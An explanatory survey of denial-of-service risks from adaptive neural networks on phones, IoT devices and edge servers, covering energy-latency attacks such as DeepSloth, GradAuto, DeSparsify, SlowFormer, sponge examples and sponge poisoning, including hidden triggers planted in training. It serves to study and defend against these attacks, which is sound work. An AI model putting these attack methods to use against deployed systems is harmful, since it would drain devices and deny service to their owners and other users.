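# Denial-of-service risks of adaptive computation on phones, IoT devices and edge servers

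## Average cost, worst-case cost and what a small device can spend

In adaptive computation, the amount of work an AI system does depends on the content of its input, not only on the input's size. Engineers use it on phones, sensors, camera boards and edge servers (small computers near the devices they serve, often shared by several clients) because most inputs are easy and a full computation on each would waste time and energy. This saves work on average, but an input of ordinary size can still take far more work than usual. On small hardware, the extra work can drain the battery, overheat the chip, cause a missed deadline or delay other users. When it keeps the device from doing its job in time, this is a denial of service.

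A camera over a shop door might use two models, one small and one large, to report whether a person is in view. The small model processes every image. If its confidence score clears a threshold, the camera reports that answer and goes back to sleep. Otherwise, it runs the large model as well. The threshold rule is a gate, a rule that determines during a run whether to stop, continue, skip work or send the input elsewhere. *Gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on tuning such two-model cascades, gives the example of a small model that needs 20% of the large one's computation. If the large model uses 1 unit of computation per image, an easy image takes 0.2 units and a hard one, which needs both models, takes 1.2. If one image in ten is hard, the average is 0.3 units, less than a third of the computation needed to run the large model every time.

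A long run of hard images eliminates that saving. The camera then does four times the average work its designer planned for, and slightly more than a camera with no small model. Its ceiling, the most work it can do on one input, is 1.2. This ceiling is set by the architecture, though other systems use a configured limit.

Jahanbazi, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices*, built a solar-powered person detector on a similar principle, using one network with an extra exit partway through. Processing an easy image stops at the first exit and uses energy $e_1$, while a hard image goes through the whole network and uses $e_2$. If a share $p$ of images exits early, the mean energy per image is $p e_1 + (1-p)e_2$. The early exit adds little to the worst case, because $e_2$ is at most $e + \delta$, where $e$ is the energy the same network would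 use without the early exit and $\delta$ is a small overhead for the exit logic. The device used about 29.6% less energy than a comparable single-exit design. An operator who budgets $e + \delta$ for every image loses only that saving when the images are hard, but a device budgeted for the mean may run out of power.

Early exits depend on the data at run time, so they cannot offer a predictable inference time, as *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) points out. Little has been published on how widely the cost varies around its mean. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025) reviewed 163 publications on computer vision and sensor fusion in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*. They found no standard experimental protocol for early exits and called for a benchmark that would record how computation varies with the input.

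### Where the cost can vary

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, sort the known cases by the part of the computation that grows. Five of these matter most on small hardware:

- Network depth varies when a gate can end the run early, skip layers or drop parts of the input. A hard input gets the full computation.
- Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and the intermediate values inside a neural network contain many zeros. An input that produces fewer of them costs more on such a chip.
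- An object detector proposes candidate boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. More candidates mean more comparisons, and sometimes more work for the tracker that follows objects from frame to frame.
- A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time until it produces a stop signal, so the length of the output drives the cost.
- A device may offload hard inputs to an edge server, which moves the cost to a machine that other clients also need.

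In most of these systems, the computation a stage needs grows with a count that depends on the data, but the rate of growth varies. For common methods of comparing boxes, it grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, while for text generation it grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

### One expensive request instead of many cheap ones

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *denial of service (DoS)* in its glossary as preventing authorized access to resources or delaying time-critical operations, where time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. By this definition, delaying a correct answer until it arrives too late also counts as denial of service.

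In a flood, the familiar form of denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends so many requests that the server runs out of bandwidth or connections, and the operator responds by limiting how many requests each client may send. Gu and colleagues contrast this with a single, well-formed request of ordinary size that triggers a disproportionate amount of internal work. If a server normally takes 10 milliseconds to handle a request, one that takes fifty times as long occupies it for half a second, in which it could have served fifty others. A limit on the number of requests would count it as one request and let it through.

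*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) gave a general account of such attacks nearly two decades before they were used on neural networks. It studied programs that usually run far faster than they do in the worst case. Its main example was the hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly. The program computes a number from each item and uses it to file the item in one of many buckets. If the items are spread evenly, inserting $n$ of them takes about $n$ steps. If they all land in one bucket, a program that checks for duplicates must compare each new item with every item already there, for a total of about $n^2/2$ comparisons.

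Crosby and Wallach computed strings that would collide in a hash table and loaded about 90,000 of them into two versions of the programming language Perl. Each version needed almost two hours of processor time for the strings built against it and under two seconds for those built against the other. This is a good control because the two sets differed only in where the strings landed in the table. Crafted input also slowed Bro, a network intrusion detector, from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. The Squid web cache slowed much less, taking 14.57 minutes for 143,000 crafted addresses and 10.55 minutes for random ones.

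These attacks still needed many inputs, though not much bandwidth. The harm to Bro came from up to 65,536 packets accumulating in one bucket, not from any single packet. Size limits therefore weakened the attack. By default, the Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request, which kept the input to a quadratic routine too small to matter. This kind of limit is an admission cap, which restricts how many items may enter a stage that requires a lot of computation. One domain-name cache stopped searching a bucket after 100 entries and treated the item as absent. This is an early example of a fallback, an answer or action that takes less computation and that a system uses when it reaches a limit.

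*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a guide for programmers, extends the warning to sorting routines and regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach proposed choosing the hash function with a secret random key, so that outsiders cannot predict which items will collide. Adaptive neural networks have no obvious equivalent. The key changes nothing that a hash table's user cares about, but a gate has to respond to the content of its input to save computation.

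### From sleep deprivation to sponge examples

Earlier and separately, Stajano and Anderson (1999) described an attack on the battery in *The Resurrecting Duckling*. Their example was a wireless thermometer that sleeps most of the time and wakes at intervals to listen for requests. A malicious user could make legitimate requests just to drain its battery. Stajano and Anderson named this the "sleep deprivation torture attack" and thought it more powerful than tying up a processor, because once the battery is flat the attacker can leave and the device stays down. They proposed reserving energy by priority. If the thermometer's main job is to send an hourly report to the weather office, answering strangers should never use the energy reserved for that report.

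Martin, Hsiao and colleagues (2004) combined the two lines of work in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers*. Besides repeated requests and malicious software, they described a "benign power attack", in which the attacker gives a valid, unmodified program data that make it draw an abnormal amount of power. Their example was an animated image whose frames were all identical, so that it looked still while the processor kept working. They estimated that attacks on mobile computers could shorten battery life by a factor of 30 to 280. That range reflects the difference in power draw between an active device and a sleeping one, and doesn't measure how much more energy one computation can use than another. For notebooks, which tended to idle rather than sleep when not in use, the corresponding ratio was only 2 to 4.

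In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks, using inputs designed to maximise energy use and delay. They started from the observation that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of energy and time. The difference they measured was large for language models and a few percent for image classifiers. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with starting the study of availability in neural networks, though its table lists two other attacks from the same year.

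### The amplification factor

A costly input, in what follows, is an input of ordinary size that makes a system do much more work than usual, whether someone crafted it or not. A benign input is an ordinary one that nobody made to raise cost. The amplification factor compares the two, and Gu and colleagues write it as

$$AF_M(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in B(x)} M(x_0)}$$

Here $x$ is the resource-intensive input, $M$ is the quantity measured (operations, time, energy or tokens), and $B(x)$ is a set of benign inputs matched to $x$. For the shop camera, a hard image takes 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 times as many operations as an easy one.

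Reports of a slowdown should give the unit and the part of the program measured. In the Bro experiment, the crafted packets multiplied processor time by about 52 for the whole program and by roughly 2,000 inside the hash-table code. Both figures are correct, but only the first helps much in judging whether Bro could keep up. Time may also rise less than the operation count, for instance when the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

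The baseline must use the same model, settings and hardware, because changing any of them can change the ratio even when the input stays the same. Different models have different maximum costs. A stricter confidence threshold sends more benign images to the camera's large model, and once more than half of them go there, the median benign cost rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the ratio for a hard image falls from 6 to 1. On a chip that skips zeros, two images can have different costs even if they would have the same cost on a chip without that feature. Gu and colleagues add batch size, the number of simultaneous requests, the type of task and the length of the input to this list.

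It is easy to compare crafted inputs with benign ones of a different length. In one language task that Shumailov and colleagues report, the natural sentences used 4.30 millijoules on a simulated chip at all three input sizes, so the ratio of crafted to natural energy use rises from about 20 to 123 largely because the crafted inputs get longer. Matching on the quantity under attack is also a mistake. If an attack lengthens answers, comparing it with benign prompts chosen for their unusually long answers raises the denominator and understates the attack's effect. When the benign median is zero, as with a detector that finds nothing in an empty street, the ratio is undefined and the absolute increase is the figure to report.

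### What runs out on small hardware

A large increase in computation does harm only if it exhausts a resource, most obviously energy. Some devices store very little energy. The solar camera that Jahanbazi and colleagues built, for example, stores its charge in a capacitor. If the power supply of such a device fails during a computation, the device risks losing both the partial result and the energy already used to produce it. Sustained load also heats a chip, which then slows itself down for protection, so every task takes longer.

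Models for the smallest devices must fit in a few kilobytes of memory, which is one reason the solar camera stores one network with two exits instead of two separate models. The same limit may leave a defender no room for a backup model.

Time can also be limited. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) describes tests of adaptive models on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, with a limit of 0.05 seconds per image for soil photographs and 0.1 seconds for a standard set of small pictures. A task's slack is the time between its normal finish and its deadline. If a soil image normally took 0.03 seconds, the slack would be 0.02 seconds. With an amplification factor of 1.5 in time, the task would still meet its deadline, but with a factor of 2 it would miss it.

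On an edge server, the scarce resource is often a place in the queue. One client's long request delays the ordinary requests that other clients have queued behind it. A factor measured only on the long request doesn't include these delays, so Gu and colleagues recommend also measuring the delay that benign clients experience during the attack.

### Who can supply a costly input

A phone's owner has little reason to drain its battery, but other people choose the content of many of the web pages, messages, pictures and documents it processes. If an assistant on the phone summarises a web page, for example, the page's author supplies part of the model's input without touching the phone.

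An attacker who targets a camera or another sensor has to control the scene, using a printed pattern, a projector or a sticker on the lens. This requires physical presence, and the pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. Gu and colleagues warn against treating such an attack as equal to a text prompt that causes the same slowdown, because the two differ so much in effort and reliability.

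An edge server also receives requests from other clients, any of whom may send one that takes a lot of computation. In some vehicle systems, nearby vehicles also contribute data. The supplier of a model has more lasting access. Someone who tampers with the training data or the stored weights can make a model use much more computation on every input, or only on inputs with a hidden trigger, and the owner may see no loss of accuracy.

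It is unclear how much attackers must know about the target model. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, says that energy-latency attacks need only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send queries and observe results without seeing inside the model. But of the 19 input-based attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tabulate, 16 were developed with full knowledge of the model, and they mark only six of those 16 as transferable to other architectures. Attacks on a private, unpublished model should therefore be harder. Secrecy gives less protection when a manufacturer ships the same model in every camera it sells, because an attacker can buy a camera and study the model.

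Even without an attacker, dusk, rain or a crowd in the doorway can keep the shop camera's small model below its threshold on image after image. Gu and colleagues exclude these naturally hard inputs from their definition of amplification, which makes sense for a survey of attacks. But an operator choosing a battery has to allow for them, because an hour of bad weather can send as many images to the large model as a deliberate attack.

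## Early exits, skipped layers and dropped tokens

The solar camera described above has one early exit, but other networks have many more. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers with 6 to 27 exits. They believed theirs was the first study of slowdown attacks on multi-exit networks.

A multi-exit network processes an image through a series of blocks. Each block turns the previous block's output into features, which are numbers that describe the image in a form that is easier to classify. At an exit, a small classifier uses the latest features to give every possible answer a probability, and a gate reduces these probabilities to one score. Some gates use the confidence, which is the highest probability, and others use the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. If the confidence is above a threshold, or the entropy is below one, the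 network returns the most probable answer and stops. Otherwise the next block runs, and the next exit applies the same test. The last exit has no gate, so the network returns its most probable answer regardless of confidence or entropy.

If a share $p_i$ of inputs leaves at exit $i$, and all the work up to and including that exit costs $c_i$, a network with $K$ exits has an expected cost per input of

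$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i c_i$$

Suppose a network has four exits, at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its full cost, and that 60, 20, 10 and 10% of inputs leave at them. The mean cost is

$$0.6 \times 25\% + 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 75\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 42.5\%$$

If every input goes to the last exit instead, the number of operations rises to 100% of a full run, or 2.35 times the mean. The increase for a single input can be larger. More than half of the benign inputs leave at the first exit, so the median benign input uses 25% of the operations, and an input that reaches the last exit has an amplification factor of 4 relative to that median. An operator choosing a battery needs the factor of 2.35, because the battery has to power the whole stream of inputs. For a deadline, whether one full run fits into the time allowed matters more than either ratio.

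The full network is the ceiling. No input can make it run blocks that it doesn't have, so the possible damage depends on how much the network normally saves. If it saves a share $s$ of the full cost on average, an attack that removes a share $r$ of those savings multiplies the mean cost by

$$1 + \frac{rs}{1-s}$$

If an attack removes all the savings, a network that saves 20% of its computation uses only 1.25 times as much as it normally does, while one that saves 90% uses ten times as much.

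The slowdown from using the last exit instead of the first depends on the hardware. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) reports the time to each exit of a six-exit version of VGG-16, an older image classifier that researchers often use for tests. In a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, the first exit took 2.27 milliseconds and the last took 18.37, about 8 times as long. On a graphics processor, the times were 0.41 and 1.96 milliseconds, so the last exit took just under 5 times as long.

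### Getting an image past the exits

Well-known attacks that change an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it don't slow down a multi-exit network. Hong and colleagues measure how a network uses its exits with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 when most inputs leave very early and 0 when none do. Their VGG-16 scored 0.77 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Two attacks designed to make multi-exit networks misclassify inputs raised the score to 0.81 and 0.85, while accuracy fell from 89% to 27% and 10%. The network became faster because inputs leave early whenever it is confident enough in its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

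DeepSloth, an attack designed by Hong and colleagues, instead alters an image so that every intermediate classifier gives all the answers nearly equal probability, which keeps confidence low and entropy high at each exit. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, DeepSloth cut the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01 and that of MSDNet, an architecture built specifically for early exits, from 0.89 to 0.06.

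Accuracy also fell, from 88% to 13% for VGG-16 and from 85% to 17% for MSDNet. So many wrong answers would probably alert an operator before the extra work did. But the slowdown doesn't depend on wrong answers. In a variant of the attack that slightly favoured the correct answer at each exit, VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02.

The attack has two practical limits. The attacker has to change the images before the network processes them, for instance by compromising the camera, and computing a perturbation for one image takes more operations than classifying it. Hong and colleagues therefore also tried a single perturbation that an attacker could compute once and add to every image. It lowered efficacy by only 3 to 21%. Looser thresholds, which let more images exit early but reduce accuracy somewhat, made the networks harder to slow this way.

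The attack had more serious effects when MSDNet was split between a small device and the cloud. The device runs the network up to the first exit and sends an image to the cloud only if the gate doesn't stop there. On CIFAR-10, it sent 5% of benign images and 96% of attacked ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with more classes, it sent 67% and 99.97%. A round trip to a nearby cloud server took about 11 milliseconds, so the attack raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet.

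The same attack on the same design gives a factor of about 20 on one set and 1.5 on the other. With the harder pictures, most of the savings were already gone without any attacker. Hong and colleagues summarise the experiment as an amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, but that range compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, so it isn't an amplification factor in the sense used here. The delays also include only the network trip, not any queue at the server.

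Early exits in language models have the same weakness. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) found that attacks designed to reduce accuracy barely slow multi-exit text models and sometimes speed them up. It introduced SAME, an attack that targets the exits themselves. Gu and colleagues report that SAME causes slowdowns of up to five times across BERT and three related text models.

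They also describe a 2024 study by Varma and colleagues with partly conflicting findings. In that study, ordinary misclassification attacks did slow a multi-exit BERT as a side effect, because the model's confidence rose and fell from one layer to the next. This matters for monitoring exits, since a run of late exits may then indicate an attack on accuracy.

An attacker who can tamper with training can instead plant a hidden trigger, as *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (2023) showed. The network still uses its early exits on ordinary inputs but continues past them when an input contains the trigger.

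### Skipped layers and narrower layers

Some networks always run to the end but skip blocks on the way. In SkipNet, a common test case, a small gating network takes the features entering a block and produces a value between 0 and 1. If the value reaches a threshold, the block runs. If not, the features pass on unchanged. Variable-width networks instead have gates within a layer, one for each channel (one of the filters the layer applies side by side), and compute only the channels whose gates are open. In both designs, computation is highest when every gate is open, and it then equals that of the full network plus a small amount for the gating networks.

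*ILFO* (Haque et al., 2020), the first attack on the energy use of adaptive networks, targeted this kind of gate. It used a network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input would need, then added noise to images to raise that estimate. The attack restored up to 100% of the operations that the networks had saved.

Two years later, *GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues) found that a change to the image that opens one gate can close another that was already open, which limits how many are open at once. GradAuto corrects for this. Across seven combinations of network and image set, it removed all of the savings in six cases and 88.9% in the seventh, while ILFO removed between 47% and 91%. A follow-up, *GradMDM* (Pan, Foo and colleagues, 2023), looked for smaller changes to the image with the same effect.

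The percentage is a share of the savings, and some of these networks save little, so even a figure of 100% may not mean a large attack. These are the results of applying the formula above to the savings that the GradAuto paper reports for ImageNet, a large standard set of photographs:

| Network | Operations saved on benign images | Savings removed by GradAuto | Increase in mean operations |
|---|---|---|---|
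| SkipNet | 15% | 100% | 1.18 times |
| SkipNet, trained further to save work | 30% | 88.9% | 1.38 times |
| ManiDP (variable width) | 49% | 100% | 1.96 times |

The attack that came closest to failing, on the second network, did more damage than the complete success on the first.

A neural ODE, which replaces the stack of layers with a numerical solver, has no such natural limit on depth. The solver keeps taking steps until it reaches a given precision or the step limit set by the operator. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called AntiNODE whose inputs took 335% longer to process than benign ones.

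### Dropped tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and represents each one as a token, as a language model does with words or parts of words. Every layer compares each token with all the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Many patches show only sky or wall, and dropping their tokens early saves a lot of computation.

Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, review attacks on three designs that decide at run time how many tokens to keep. Their gates read different things:

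- A-ViT gives each token a score at every layer, computed from the token's own features, and adds the scores up. When the sum reaches a threshold, the token drops out.
- ATS looks at how much attention each square receives from the class token, a special token that collects information for the final answer. If a few squares receive most of the attention, few tokens survive. If the attention is even, most of them do.
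- AdaViT has a small trained decision network in each block, which can switch off tokens, parts of the attention mechanism or the entire block.

In all three, the ceiling is the transformer with nothing dropped. For the model in the comparison, that is 4.60 billion operations per image.

In the SlowFormer attack (2023), the attacker computes one square patch in advance and can paste it at a fixed position on any image. The DeSparsify attack (2024) computes faint noise for each image and spreads it over the whole picture. Both attacks shift the value that controls the gate so that the gate keeps more tokens.

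| Design | Billions of operations, benign | With SlowFormer | With DeSparsify | Savings removed by DeSparsify | Increase with DeSparsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 100% | 1.24 times |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 73% | 1.35 times |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 43% | 1.45 times |

Again the two measures rank the designs in opposite orders. A-ViT lost all its savings, but those savings were small, whereas AdaViT kept more than half of its savings and still had the largest increase in operations. Gu and colleagues write that DeSparsify raises operations by 44 to 100%, but those figures closely match the share of savings removed. The increases calculated from the operation counts are 24 to 45%.

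The attacks also differ in how visible they are. In these tests, SlowFormer's patch reduced the models' accuracy by 76 to 78 percentage points, and DeSparsify's noise reduced it by at most 1.2. The noise is therefore much harder to notice in the output, but the attacker needs access to the image file or the camera's data stream to add it. A person could print a patch and hold it in front of a lens, and Gu and colleagues report that a patch covering as little as 2% of the image can be enough for an attack. However, Goyal and colleagues list physical versions of these attacks as unexplored.

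Token dropping in language models has the same weakness. Skimming models drop words that seem unimportant. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called No-Skim that keeps the models from dropping words and raises the number of operations by two to three times.

A model can be designed to drop the same number of tokens for every input. *When and What to Prune?* (2026) describes a method for a model that controls robots. In its main setting, the method halves the number of image tokens at three fixed points, from 256 down to 32. The image affects which tokens are kept, but an attacker can't increase their number by changing the image. The drawback is that a cluttered scene gets no more tokens than an empty one.

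### Expert routing

Some large language models have layers made up of several sub-networks, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token based on the token's internal representation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The number of operations per token is therefore the same for every input, so the average equals the maximum.

Time can still vary when the experts are on different devices. If most tokens go to the same two experts, the devices that hold them become overloaded while the others wait. Gu and colleagues describe RepetitionCurse, an attack that uses crafted prompts to produce this imbalance. It made Mixtral-8x7B take 3.06 times as long to respond. They also cite Misrouter, which slowed models by two to four times and required only the ability to send queries.

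Neither figure carries over directly to a phone or a single edge server. When one chip holds all the experts, no other device sits idle waiting for it. The risk applies to an edge installation that splits a model across several boards. In the worst case, processing there takes as long as the busiest board would need if every token went to its experts.

### Attacks without knowledge of the model

Most of the large effects above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. These include ILFO, GradAuto, SAME, SlowFormer, DeSparsify and the attacks behind the main DeepSloth results. An attacker without that knowledge can build a substitute model and design inputs that slow it, which may also slow the real target.

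DeepSloth was much weaker when Hong and colleagues prepared the images on a substitute model instead of the target. Images prepared on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, compared with 0.01 in the white-box attack. Images prepared on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, whose efficacy fell from 0.89 to 0.87. When the substitute had the right architecture but only a tenth of the training data, efficacy fell to 0.66. A substitute trained on a related 100-class image dataset lowered it slightly further, to 0.63.

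Images prepared on MSDNet also affected SkipNet, which has no early exits. SkipNet's average savings in operations fell from about 50% to about 32%, so it performed 1.36 times as many operations, and its accuracy fell from about 94% to 37%. For vision transformers, by contrast, Goyal and colleagues report that inputs made for one token-dropping design often work poorly on another.

Other attacks need only queries from the start. *EREBA* (Haque and Yang, 2022) tests the energy use of adaptive networks without access to their internals. It learns to predict how much energy an input will need and uses the predictions to generate high-energy inputs. Gu and colleagues report increases of up to 2,000% over benign inputs, or 21 times the energy. This requires the benign input to use less than 5% of the energy of the high-energy one. None of the skipping networks in the GradAuto experiments saves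 close to 95% on average, so the figure is probably an extreme case and a poor guide to how fast a stream of such inputs would drain a battery.

For text, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, tested three kinds of early exit on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Their attack, WAFFLE (2023), produces natural-looking text that keeps a model from exiting early. It significantly reduced the computation saved by all three methods, in both white-box and black-box settings. According to Gu and colleagues, it also found triggers that work across inputs, so an attacker doesn't have to compute a new attack each time. This is an advantage against a device that processes text from many sources.

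Gu and colleagues list more recent work in this direction. SPLAT is a stealthy black-box attack on multi-exit models. In a 2025 study, Rathnasuriya and Yang treat early exits, token dropping and expert routing as one class and report two to eight times the usual overhead across them.

Attackers may also be able to learn about a private model from its answers and response times. *A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks* (2023) trains a copy of a network from its answers to queries, then searches for the exit rule that best reproduces its behaviour. An attacker could use the copy as the substitute model for a slowdown attack. In the tests in *Weaponizing the Exit*, response time alone was enough to identify an image's exit in more than 99% of cases, both in the trusted environment and on the graphics processor. An attacker who can measure time this precisely can tell which trial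 inputs went deepest. Over a network, variable delays would make it harder to detect the timing differences, which are often only a few milliseconds.

### From saved operations to time and energy

ILFO, GradAuto and SlowFormer report results in operations, but a device's battery life depends on energy and its deadlines on time. Running time can change much less than the number of operations. In the robot-control method in *When and What to Prune?*, dropping tokens removed 60.5% of the operations but shortened the run by only 37.8%, from 178 to 111 milliseconds. Restoring all the dropped tokens would therefore multiply operations by 2.5 but time by only 1.6.

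An attack can raise energy use by more than it raises the operation count. Goyal and colleagues report that DeSparsify added 24 to 45% to the operation count but raised energy use by about 72% and memory use by about 37%, while the number of images processed per second changed by only about 8%. On a battery-powered camera, an 8% slowdown would seldom cause a missed deadline, but a 72% rise in energy use would shorten battery life by about 42% if the model were the only load. The experiments used desktop graphics cards, however, and the balance between extra energy use and slowdown could be quite different on a phone chip or a microcontroller. Goyal and colleagues also note that ATS spends extra time selecting tokens, so an image that keeps all of them can take longer than it would in a transformer that never drops any.

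Evidence from small devices is limited. An attack called DDAS aims to use up the battery, time and memory of IoT devices by forcing their adaptive networks along the longest path. Gu and colleagues describe its design but give no measurements.

An operator can measure the maximum time and energy per input on a particular board without running an attack. Setting the exit thresholds so high that no input can meet them, or forcing every gate open, makes the network do its full computation on ordinary images. The measured time and energy can then replace the operation counts $c_i$ in the cost formula.

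## Hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros

Even when a network runs every layer on every image, some images can use more energy than others. The difference comes from activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. In many networks, a large share of these values are exactly zero, a property called activation sparsity. Most of the zeros come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip can skip the multiplication and sometimes the memory transfer. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite a finding that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involve a zero. They report that Cnvlutin, an early accelerator that skipped these operations, halved the energy use of several image networks.

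### What a skipped zero saves

Most of the energy figures below come from a chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote. It assumes that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that a multiplication takes 3.7. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 activations and uses each one in 500 multiplications. A non-zero activation then costs 1,950 + 500 × 3.7 = 3,800 picojoules, and a skipped zero costs nothing. The layer also has to fetch its weights, the numbers it learned in training, whatever the image shows. With 1,000 weights, that adds a fixed 1.95 microjoules. If a share $d$ of the activations is non-zero, the layer's energy in microjoules is

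$$E(d) = 1.95 + 3.8d$$

| Share of zeros | Energy on a zero-skipping chip | Increase over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.85 microjoules | none |
| 40% | 4.23 microjoules | 1.10 times |
| 0% | 5.75 microjoules | 1.49 times |

From the first row to the second, the number of non-zero activations rises by a fifth but energy use rises by only a tenth, because fetching the weights takes the same amount of energy in both.

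A chip that computes every value uses 5.75 microjoules in all three cases, so an attacker gains nothing by removing zeros, though the owner also saves no energy from having them. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary software for graphics processors generally computes every value too. Some models also have almost no zeros to skip. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU in their test models with a variant that lets small negative values through. Energy use then came close to the maximum even on a simulated zero-skipping chip.

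A zero-skipping chip uses at most its dense energy, the energy it would use if it computed everything. If an ordinary image uses a fraction $\rho$ of the dense energy, any other image can use at most $1/\rho$ times as much as the ordinary one.

### Crafted images and plain ones

For text, most of the extra energy that Shumailov and colleagues measured came from longer sequences of tokens. Image classifiers usually crop or scale every picture to one size, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros. On the simulated chip, the most effective crafted images used 2.6% more energy than natural photographs with the classifier ResNet-50, 3.6% more with DenseNet-121 and 2.9% more with MobileNetV2, a model small enough for phones. On a real graphics processor, the crafted images took no longer to process than natural photographs.

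The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of up to 8%, which matches the gap between crafted images and random noise for MobileNetV2. Noise is a poor baseline because it produces more zeros than natural photographs do and so uses less energy.

Natural photographs already used 76 to 84% of the dense energy in these simulations, so no image could have used more than about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much energy as a natural photograph. DenseNet-121 had even less room for an increase because, by the paper's calculation, at most 82.9% of its values can be non-zero, and natural photographs already reached 80.4%.

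Te Lintelo and colleagues also put the increase for image classifiers at no more than 3% and, according to Gu and colleagues, could not reproduce the original results. But Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, rebuilt both of the original attack methods and measured shares of non-zero values within about 0.04 of the published figures on average. There is some doubt about how well the attack reproduces, but none of these papers reports more than a few percent of extra energy over natural images.

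Müller and Quiring also explained why the attack works. The crafted images had large areas of flat colour, as did the natural photographs that produced the fewest zeros. A convolutional layer compares small parts of the image with learned patterns. A flat area matches none of them strongly, so the responses cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalization then rescales and shifts these responses. For each pattern, training fixes a threshold above which a response ends up positive, and in common networks that threshold is more often below zero than above it. Responses close to zero therefore tend to exceed the threshold together, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. A detailed image produces widely spread responses, many of which fall below the threshold and become zeros.

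Across seven classifiers, almost uniform images gave 10 to 20% more non-zero values after ReLU than average photographs. The 100 ordinary photographs with the fewest zeros gave 7 to 15% more. The older methods needed between 23 minutes and more than two hours to make one image, while finding a suitable photograph took seconds. Images that produced few zeros in one network also tended to do so in the others, so an attacker doesn't need to know the model.

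These percentages refer to counts of values, not energy. In the simulations by Shumailov and colleagues, the percentage rise in energy was a third to two-fifths of the rise in this count. At that ratio, the uniform images would use roughly 3 to 8% more energy than an average photograph. Underwater scenes and pictures with a lot of sky are naturally uniform, so a camera filming them may use slightly more energy than its average for hours without any attacker. Retraining can recover part of the lost saving. When Müller and Quiring trained a ResNet-18 further on uniform photographs, the share of zeros on such images rose by 4.5%.

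### Models that arrive with fewer zeros

An attacker who can influence training can make a model use more energy on every input. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. The attacker might be a firm that trains models for customers, or a participant in federated learning, in which many parties each contribute updates to a shared model. Normal training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the error $L$ on the training data $D$. The attacker also rewards non-zero activations on a part $P$ of the data:

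$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

Here $E$ estimates the number of non-zero activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight they get relative to accuracy.

This attack makes benign inputs use more energy too, so the amplification factor doesn't capture it. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on the same ordinary inputs is more useful. Cinà and colleagues did this in the simulator for two classifiers on small pictures (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA). The ceilings in the table are $1/\rho$ for each clean model.

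| Images | Network | Clean model's share of dense energy | Ceiling | Energy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 75% | 1.34 times | 1.23 times |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 69% | 1.45 times | 1.30 times |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 77% | 1.30 times | 1.26 times |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 71% | 1.41 times | 1.35 times |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 67% | 1.49 times | 1.46 times |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 63% | 1.59 times | 1.57 times |

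In the last row, poisoning removed nearly all the benefit of skipping zeros. Changing only the inputs removed far less of it, because an input's influence on activations weakens in deeper layers, whereas training can change every layer.

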